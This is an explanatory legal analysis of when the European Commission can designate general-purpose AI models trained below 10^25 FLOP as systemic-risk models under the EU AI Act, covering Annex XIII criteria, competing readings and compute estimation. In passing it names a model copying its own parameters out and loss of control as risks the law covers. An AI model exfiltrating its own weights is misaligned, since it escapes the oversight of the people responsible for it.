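# Designating AI models below the compute threshold as systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act

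## The two tiers of general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose models on which such products can be built. A company that builds a large language model and offers it in the EU has duties under Chapter V even if it never makes a product of its own or gives the model away for free.

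Chapter V of the Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Every provider of such a model has duties that mostly concern documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable or most influential models have further duties on safety and security. The Act calls a model in this upper tier a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. Models usually enter the upper tier because of the size of their training run. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training has used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also move a model into the upper tier by its own decision, called a designation, even if the training run stayed below that threshold. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through a department called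 the AI Office.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose. Under Article 3(63) of the Act, such a model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, but according to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, models with at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) that are trained on a large amount of data should count as general.

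The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers a workable test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission checked this threshold against eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and only one fell below the threshold. An earlier draft of the guidelines had a different figure, based partly on models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained with less compute. The Commission dropped those models as unrepresentative of the ones the Act is meant to cover. The test gives language special weight because models that generate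 it can also use it to store knowledge and to reason, more than they can with any other kind of output.

The test is an indicator, with exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the test because it generates text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because transcription is a narrow task. It takes the same view of a music generator. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

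The systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP is one hundred times the 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models. Apart from the occasional versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, every model that the Commission could designate below the threshold falls between the two.

### What a provider must do in each tier

The lower tier is about records and disclosure. The text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page contains four main duties. A provider must:

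- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks;
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the works whose owners have reserved their rights;
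- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 53 requires providers to document their testing, but it sets no standard for the tests and does not require anyone to reduce the risks they reveal.

The European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines list the obligations that Article 55 adds for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks across the Union, including their sources in how it develops and releases the model. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate,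 to national authorities. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

These duties are ongoing. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout a model's life, which it takes to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that gives a model its general abilities. It also interprets "serious incident" broadly, including serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out.

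Most providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and that the Commission and the member states have accepted as adequate. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security only to those with systemic-risk models. Providers may comply by other means, but they must explain why those means suffice, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

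Designation changes most for providers of open-source models, because they lose exemptions that apply only in the lower tier. There, they are exempt from both documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative, but still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, the model must be free of charge, and its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The Commission also considers a model ineligible if it is available only on the provider's own website and that website carries paid advertising.

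None of these exemptions apply in the upper tier. If the Commission designates an open-source provider's model, the provider must meet all the duties in Articles 53, 54 and 55, rather than only two substantive ones. Some of these duties are poorly suited to open release. For example, continuous risk mitigation is harder for a company once other people have downloaded the model's parameters and can alter them.

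### When the duties apply

The duties of both tiers and the Commission's power to designate models have applied since 2 August 2025, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to mitigate a risk or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

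Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain these models if past actions cannot be undone or the burden would be disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify what is missing.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In late August 2026, the AI Office used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates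 them to 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions because they had not published a training summary. Other requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and their recipients included some of the developers of the most advanced models.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Both thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25, are amounts of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gives reasons for using this measure: models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can check it to some extent, and it rises with cost, so the burden of regulation falls on companies with large budgets. The study also calls compute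 an imperfect proxy.

The common way to estimate it needs two numbers. One is the count of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The other is the count of active parameters, those that take part in processing any given token. The formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train the model on each token. The forward pass, which computes a prediction, takes about two operations, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four.

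The Commission's guidelines give the formula for dense models, in which every parameter is always active. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which routes each token through only a few of the model's subnetworks. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters for these models. Such a model can have a very large total number of parameters and still take relatively little compute to train.

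The formula also gives the amount of training data at which a model crosses the threshold. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, operations per token, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens. That is a realistic amount, since two of the small models the Commission used to check its 10^23 cutoff were trained on 36 trillion tokens each. With 36 trillion tokens, a model with 30 billion active parameters would stay under the threshold, at about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 405 billion parameters would cross it after only about 4 trillion tokens.

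Erben and colleagues tested the accuracy of this simple formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for long passages of text gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved

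Chips run well below their peak speed on average because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. In language-model training, they usually achieve between 20% and 60% of the peak. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At half of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about two weeks on the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

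Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it works with any training technique and reveals less about the model's design and the size of the dataset, which companies prefer to keep confidential. An outsider without access to a developer's logs can use the parameter formula if the developer has published the two numbers it requires. The methods usually agree. When some of the inputs are guesses, they differ by at most a factor of two, which is a large difference for a model near the threshold.

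Even a provider's own figure can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the number it reports. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore actually exceed 10^25. The total counted toward the threshold is cumulative and includes more than the main training run.

### The ways into the upper tier

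The European Commission's *Article 51* page contains three routes to systemic-risk classification, one of which is compute. When a provider's extra duties begin depends on the route.

| Way in | Provision | What decides it | When the extra duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities assessed directly | Article 51(1)(a) | Technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that the model has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models | When the model has those capabilities |
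| Capabilities presumed from compute | Article 51(2) | Training used more than 10^25 FLOP; the provider may argue that the model is an exception | When the model crosses the threshold |
| Designation | Article 51(1)(b) | The Commission finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |

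The presumption also extends to some modified models. If a company retrains another provider's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a new systemic-risk model. Ordinary fine-tuning, the light retraining that adapts a model to a particular job, uses far less compute.

Direct assessment could bring a model of any size into the upper tier without a decision by the Commission, but when the Commission issued its guidelines in 2025, it had not yet specified the tools and benchmarks to use. It is to specify them in delegated acts, which can amend or supplement parts of the law. Until it does, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a large modification of a systemic-risk model. A company with a very capable model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP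 therefore need not report it as a candidate for the upper tier. For the duties of Article 55 to apply to that model from a definite date, the Commission has to designate it.

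## What the Commission must find before it designates a model

Article 51(1)(b) of the Act allows the European Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold. Under the Commission's consolidated text, the model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", which covers high-impact capabilities, and the Commission must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. Lawyers can disagree about which models the Commission should use for comparison, whether it must also prove a danger to the public, and whether wide use can make up for modest abilities.

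Under Article 52(4), on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission "may" designate a model on the basis of Annex XIII, so a model that meets the test can still stay in the lower tier. The Commission also bears the burden of proof, because no presumption exists below the compute threshold. Above the threshold, the provider has to produce evidence that the presumption is wrong for its model.

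Article 52(1) separately allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks and that nobody has notified to it. The Commission interprets this power as a remedy against providers that had a duty to notify and did not. Few providers of sub-threshold models have that duty, so Article 51(1)(b) is the relevant provision for nearly all of them.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

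The Act defines both terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page has the exact wording. A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those shown by the "most advanced" general-purpose models (Article 3(64)). Because the definition compares a model with others, a model can stop meeting this definition without changing, once better models appear. The Commission accepts this in its guidelines, where it rejects a fixed level of capability and expects the required level to change over time.

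Systemic risk has a longer definition, in Article 3(65), with three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
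- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means that it can spread from the model to the many companies and products that depend on it.

A capability is something a model can do, and a risk is a harm that might follow. For example, a model may be among the best in the world at finding software flaws, which is a high-impact capability that testers can measure. The corresponding systemic risk is that attackers use the model, or products built on it, to break into many networks. To assess that risk, the Commission would need to know who can use the model, how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

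The definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities overlap because the second is one element of the first. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that high-impact capabilities are therefore necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient. Much of the disagreement about designation comes from this overlap, since Article 51(1)(b) mentions capabilities and impact but does not repeat the definition of systemic risk.

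### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must take these criteria into account:

- (a) the number of parameters in the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the model's types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each;
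- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its range of tasks, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its access to tools;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model has a certain number of business users;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Hacker and colleagues count only one of the seven criteria as connected to compute. Only one mentions it, but criteria (a) and (b) are closely related to it, since the usual estimate of training compute multiplies parameters by tokens. A model below the threshold will often look small on all three, so the case for designating it will usually have to rest on what it can do (criteria d and e) or how many people and companies use it (criteria f and g).

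None of the criteria in Annex XIII is about harm, so the annex does not require the Commission to consider past incidents, the likely number of victims or the quality of the provider's safeguards.

### Equivalent to which models?

The articles of the Act and its recitals give different answers. An argument from the articles leads to what may be called the frontier reading:

1. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities equivalent to those in point (a), which are high-impact capabilities.
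2. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.
3. The most advanced models keep improving, and the definition does not refer to the models of any particular year.
4. A model therefore qualifies on capability only if it is roughly level with the best models at the time of the decision.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page supports a less demanding test, the threshold reading:

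1. Recital 111 allows designation if a model's capabilities or impact are "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold".
2. The set threshold is 10^25 FLOP. It captures every general-purpose model trained with more compute than that, including models that led the field in 2023 and have since fallen behind.
3. A model therefore qualifies if it is as capable as the models above the threshold, even if the best models are far ahead of it.

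Suppose that in 2026 a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It performs as well as a leading 2023 model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but clearly worse than the leading models of 2026. The Commission can designate it for its capabilities on the threshold reading, because it matches a model above the threshold, but not on the frontier reading, which compares it with the leading models of 2026.

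The threshold reading has the advantage of treating similar models alike. The older model belongs to the upper tier unless its provider has persuaded the Commission otherwise. The new model can do the same things and presumably the same harm, but on the frontier reading its provider has none of the extra duties. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which models at the frontier can lose their status when newer ones overtake them, even though their risks and uses have not changed.

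One objection is that recitals are not binding. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal liability for frontier AI, calls them "nonbinding but clarifying". A recital can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it cannot replace a term that the Act defines. Supporters of the threshold reading can answer that the recital clarifies "equivalent", which the Act never defines. They can add that Article 51(2) presumes that every model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, so a model equivalent to one of those is legally equivalent to a model with high-impact capabilities.

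This answer is weak because the presumption is only a rule of evidence. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider above the threshold can rebut it by showing that its model is not among the most advanced at the time of notification. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then leave the systemic-risk tier because its model trails the frontier. It would be strange if the Commission could put a model below the threshold into that tier for having the same capabilities.

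The legislature probably did not expect the two tests to diverge this much. Under recital 111, the threshold should change over time as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission likewise says in its questions and answers that it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. The tests diverge because the threshold is still 10^25. If it had kept pace, a model equivalent to those above it would also be close to the frontier.

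Neither reading is precise. The threshold reading doesn't specify whether a model must equal the weakest model above 10^25 FLOP or a typical one, which can differ a great deal. The frontier reading depends on how many models count as "the most advanced". The Act uses the plural, and the Commission's guidelines refer to models "amongst" the most advanced, so a model need not equal the best one. Hacker and colleagues observe that the group becomes even harder to identify when progress slows and many models have similar abilities.

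The word "equivalent" may also allow some leeway. If a model had to match the frontier in every respect, Article 51(1)(b) would add little to point (a) on capabilities. A model slightly behind the leaders, or ahead in some areas and behind in others, could plausibly count as equivalent. A model at the level of 2023 would need much more leeway. The frontier reading therefore fits the Act better, and the Commission would take a considerable legal risk if it designated a 2023-level model on its capabilities alone.

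### Whether the Commission must also prove systemic risk

On a one-step reading, the Commission needs to find only that a sub-threshold model equals the best models of its time. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, a model has systemic risk under the law if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, a model belongs to the upper tier from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51(1).

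Hacker and colleagues argue for two steps. They accept that Article 51(1), which requires a model to meet "any" of its conditions, seems at first to make high-impact capabilities sufficient. Their argument against that conclusion relies on the purpose and structure of the Act:

1. The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, and Article 3(65) defines that term separately from the conditions in Article 51.
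2. The definition requires more than high-impact capabilities, since the risk must also be significant and able to spread at scale.
3. A very advanced model might not present such a risk, for instance because its guardrails are nearly perfect.
4. The Commission must therefore find that a model presents systemic risk as well as that it meets a condition in Article 51.

Article 52 offers some support for requiring the Commission to find that a model presents systemic risks before designating it. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", and Article 52(5) allows the provider to ask it later to reassess whether the model still presents them. If a designation can end because the model no longer presents these risks, it seems natural to require the Commission to find them before it designates the model.

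But that argument is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 51(1). A model "shall" be classified in the upper tier if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which mentions systemic risk. Recital 111 also contains the link that Hacker and colleagues find missing, because it considers a model to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities, or a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. On this view, the legislature has already decided that such models are risky enough, so the Commission does not need to prove it for each one.

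Article 52(2) supports the same conclusion for models that qualify under point (a). It allows a provider to try to show that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, which makes the absence of risk a defence for the provider to establish. That defence would be unnecessary if the Commission had to prove the risk first.

The example of near-perfect guardrails is also weak. In its guidelines, the Commission rejects safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the upper tier. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must continue to assess and mitigate, partly through those safeguards. Also, a provider whose model stayed out of the upper tier because of its guardrails would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

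The consequence for designation is less clear, because providers of designated models cannot use the defence in Article 52(2). They can only request a reassessment, no earlier than six months after the decision and with new reasons. Hacker and colleagues could argue that the Act omits the defence because the Commission must already have established the risk before designating a model. The legislature may instead have wanted designation to depend only on the Annex XIII criteria. The wording of Article 52(5) supports this second explanation, since the Commission reassesses even whether a model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII".

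The one-step reading is stronger, but the Commission could still include a finding of risk to protect its decision against a legal challenge. It would have to name at least one risk and produce evidence for each part of the definition. It could start with the four risks specified in the Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

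The hardest part to prove may be that the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings:

- **A specific category of risk.** The risk must be of a kind that only the most advanced models present. Hardly any risk would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **A specific level of risk.** The same kind of risk may exist in older models, but the most advanced ones make it significantly more likely or more severe. If they give a would-be bioterrorist much more help than older models do, the risk qualifies.
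- **A link to capabilities that advanced models have.** The capability need not be exclusive to them. Even the ability to write text would do, so large-scale discrimination and false statements by chatbots could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider definition but conclude that the test of risk level fits the current law best. The test matches the Act's general concept of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110, in which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Oddly, though, if old and new models are about equally dangerous in some respect, the test does not count that danger as systemic, however great it is.

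The Commission would also have to show a significant impact on the Union market. If "market" meant only commerce, a model that discriminated against millions of people might fall outside the definition because its economic effects are diffuse. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU market. They acknowledge that the wording is not conclusive and seems to require proof of a separate effect on the market.

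### Designation for impact alone

The Act allows designation for "capabilities or an impact". Impact could matter for a model that is far from the frontier but has a very large number of users. The drafting is a problem, however, because the impact must be equivalent to what is in point (a), which contains only capabilities. In its questions and answers, the Commission describes the purpose of designation as capturing models "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models". This makes the most advanced models the point of comparison but doesn't provide a way to measure impact.

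The case against designation for impact alone is a simple deduction from the definitions:

1. Designation puts a model in the class of models with systemic risk.
2. Systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. A model without high-impact capabilities cannot present a risk that is specific to them.
4. The Commission therefore cannot designate a model of ordinary capability, however many people use it.

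The Commission relies on the third premise elsewhere. Its guidelines let a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold establish that the model presents no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 also starts from the idea that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

On the other side, some of the text suggests that a model can be designated without high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) itself uses the word "or", and recital 111 also presents significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern only reach. If every designated model needed high-impact capabilities, "or an impact" would add nothing to the test, and courts are generally reluctant to read a law in a way that makes some of its words redundant. Under the guidelines, even after the Commission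 accepts a provider's argument that a model above the threshold should leave the upper tier, it may later designate the model under Annex XIII. This hints that designation can rest on something other than capability, although the model might also have improved in the meantime.

As a compromise, reach could make up for part of a gap in capability without making capability irrelevant, since the definition of systemic risk mentions reach as one way a risk can come to have a significant impact on the market. A widely used model would then qualify if it were slightly behind the frontier, but not if it were mediocre. However, the recital plainly makes reach an alternative to capability, and it sets no minimum level of capability for models that qualify through their reach.

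The EU has regulated by reach alone before. The Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, and Hacker and colleagues note that it does not require a platform to be among the "most advanced". Annex XIII of the AI Act also sets a number of users at which high impact is presumed. Opponents of designation for impact alone would therefore not have a very strong argument if they said that the legislature knew how to write such a test and wrote a different one for AI models.

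What the Commission must find depends largely on whether it must prove systemic risk separately. On the one-step reading, a model qualifies if it has an equivalent impact, and the Commission does not also have to satisfy the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). On the two-step reading, it does, and a model of ordinary capability will fail the first part of that definition. The table applies both readings to three hypothetical models below the compute threshold. For the two-step reading, it uses the risk-level test that Hacker and colleagues believe the law requires.

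| Sub-threshold model in 2026 | One step, frontier reading | One step, threshold reading | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the best models of 2026, few users | Yes, for capability | Yes, for capability | Yes, if the Commission also proves a systemic risk |
| Level with a leading model of 2023, few users | No | Yes, for capability | No |
| Ordinary capability, a very large number of users | Yes, for impact | Yes, for impact | No |

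Hacker and colleagues think the Act makes a policy mistake by tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to create fake nude pictures. They propose defining systemic risk without reference to how advanced a model is, then setting out separately which models have the extra duties. Until the legislature does this, Article 51, the recital and the annex together support designation based on impact more strongly than the definition weighs against it. A provider with many users and a mediocre model would still have a serious argument against designation in court.

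### Whether the list is exhaustive and one criterion can be enough

Annex XIII appears to be a closed list. It requires the Commission to take into account "the following criteria" and does not add that others may be relevant. The "such as" in Recital 111 introduces examples of the criteria in the annex and does not permit the Commission to go beyond them. Article 52(4) also empowers the Commission to specify and update the criteria by delegated act, to which the Parliament and the Council can object. The Commission would have little need for that power if it could add new criteria whenever it designated a model.

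One could argue that the Commission may consider other factors, since Article 51(1)(b) only requires it to "have regard" to the criteria in Annex XIII. This may matter little in practice, because criterion (e) covers capability evaluations in general and could accommodate most new tests. Facts about release are harder to fit under the criteria. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks could reflect how a provider will place a model on the market, but Annex XIII has no criterion for whether anyone can download the model's parameters.

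A closed list would also create a problem for the two-step reading. Under that reading, the Commission would have to prove systemic risk, but the annex has no criterion for how severe a harm is or how it spreads, so the Commission would have to consider that evidence under Article 3(65) instead. Supporters of the one-step reading can take this gap as a sign that the Act does not require such proof.

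Recital 111 requires "an overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII, so the Commission must look at all seven. The Act gives them no weights and sets no minimum number on which a model must score highly. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which argues for designating a model of proteins, emphasises that a model qualifies if it meets "any" of the conditions in Article 51(1). That is correct, but "any" refers to the choice between points (a) and (b). It does not mean that matching one item in Annex XIII, such as the reference to biological sequences, is enough.

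One criterion can still be decisive after the Commission has considered the others. Excellent results under criterion (e) could outweigh a small number of parameters and users, because evaluations measure the capabilities that the Commission has to compare. A large number of parameters is unlikely to be decisive, since it is at best indirect evidence of what a model can do. The most contested question is whether criterion (f) can be decisive. Its presumption establishes high impact on the internal market, but the Commission would still have to decide whether that impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

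## Why training compute misses some capable models

The power to designate matters mainly because a model can be highly capable without having needed more than 10^25 FLOP of training. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of training compute. They can also benefit from computation that the Commission does not count, such as the training of another model whose answers they use as data.

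### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute as an "initial filter". A regulator uses it to pick out models for closer study, and evaluations of those models then determine which safeguards they need. Through the threshold, the regulator learns which large models exist, and their developers have to spend money on understanding the risks. Heim later made much the same case in the Joint Research Centre study he co-wrote with Erben and colleagues.

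The argument depends largely on timing:

1. A first filter has to work early and cheaply, because regulators apply it to every developer.
2. Some other measures are closer to risk but arrive too late. Capability evaluations need a trained model, and a count of users needs a released one.
3. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, before training starts.
4. More compute tends to produce more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, since many abilities have harmful uses and people rely more heavily on capable models.
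5. Compute is therefore the best first filter available, even though it is a crude measure of risk.

Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer that cuts compute to stay under it gets a worse model if the architecture and training method stay the same. Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used, and training costs more as compute increases. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

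The fourth premise is the contested one. Erben and colleagues present a comparison of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute tend to be better at predicting the next token. But compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many practical tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a serious limitation for a law about systemic risk, because a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know about that specific ability.

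In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), as summarised by Erben and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. Training compute also doesn't account for data quality and optimisation techniques, which often drive capability. She finds no clear scientific justification for the 10^25 threshold and expects any fixed number to become obsolete quickly.

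Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the function of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter. Such a filter can miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, provided that a later step corrects the errors. Erben and colleagues concede that smaller models will reach capabilities that once required more compute, and point to designation under Article 51(1)(b) as the remedy. This answer is sound in principle, but it works only if the Commission uses the power. Their answer on data quality is weaker. They would adjust the threshold to account for better data, but they recommend raising it, which would leave more models for the Commission to designate one by one.

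Erben and colleagues write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities "has weakened". They attribute this to synthetic data, training in which a model learns from its own attempts, and extra computation when people use the model. They still consider compute the best proxy available before release. The Act uses cumulative compute, which also includes later stages of development, so it can capture some of what a pre-training figure misses, depending on what the Commission counts.

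### The general counting rule

Under Recital 111, training compute includes any computation meant to make the model more capable before its release, whether the developer spends it on pre-training, on fine-tuning or on generating synthetic data. The European Commission interprets this broadly in its guidelines, under which providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Computation that directly updates the parameters always counts, while evaluations and red-teaming are excluded because they only assess what the model can do.

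Every operation counts equally toward the compute threshold, whatever its numerical precision. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second when a developer halves the precision, so less precise training is faster and cheaper, but it does not lower the total that the provider has to report.

Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, which makes it impractical to measure the compute each time. The broader rule now fits practice better, since some developers spend a much larger share of their compute after pre-training than before.

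### More efficient training methods

Researchers regularly find ways to train a model of the same quality with fewer operations. They may change the architecture, as with the mixture-of-experts design, or improve the order and settings of training. Once other developers learn of these methods, they can also reach the same capability with less compute.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, matching a run of 10^25 FLOP after t years takes:

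compute needed = 10^25 ÷ g^t

The result for three years varies enormously with the rate:

| Efficiency gain per year | Total gain after three years | Compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | about 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

If the compute needed for such a run fell threefold each year, its cost would drop from $7 million to about $260,000 in three years, even if chips became no cheaper. If the compute fell sixfold each year, the run would use less than the 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models.

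The published rates are too uncertain to show which row is closest to the truth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from about 5.3 down to 1.8 times a year, so the rate of six is slightly above that range. Compounded over three years, the gains at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 25.

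Their estimate also concerns the prediction of text, which is a different ability from writing working software or planning an experiment. Researchers could test efficiency directly by retraining a model without a particular technique and measuring how much worse it became. Erben and colleagues say such experiments are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest models, and ask whether the authorities could fund them. Progress may also come in jumps, so a smooth yearly rate could be misleading for any particular year.

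The Commission's guidelines don't count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, including compute spent on exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training. A company could spend 10^25 FLOP on experiments, discover a better method, and then report only the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used in the final run. Erben and colleagues support this exclusion because such experiments advance the field in general and can't be attributed to a single model.

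How much training efficiency matters for designation depends on which models the Commission uses for comparison. If it uses older models trained with 10^25 FLOP, a model that matches them with less compute is already a candidate. If it uses the most advanced current models, that model usually is not a candidate, because the largest developers benefit from the same methods and have tended to put the compute they save into bigger training runs. The training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A company that stays just below the threshold therefore falls further behind the leaders unless it has a method they lack or obtains capability in some other way.

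### Better training data

The usual formula for training compute treats all tokens alike. A model learns more from a clear worked solution than from the hundredth copy of an advertisement, but a token of either adds the same amount to the total. Developers can raise the average quality of the training data by removing poor material, paying experts to write new examples, or having another model generate them.

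Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more training compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

These results overstate how much data can improve general capability. The training targeted one kind of problem, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects. Erben and colleagues cite research in which broader reasoning improved markedly at around 1.6 billion parameters. A small model trained this way could excel at one task and still be far from the frontier overall.

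Under the Commission's approach, training compute includes the forward passes used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded data count too, so a provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

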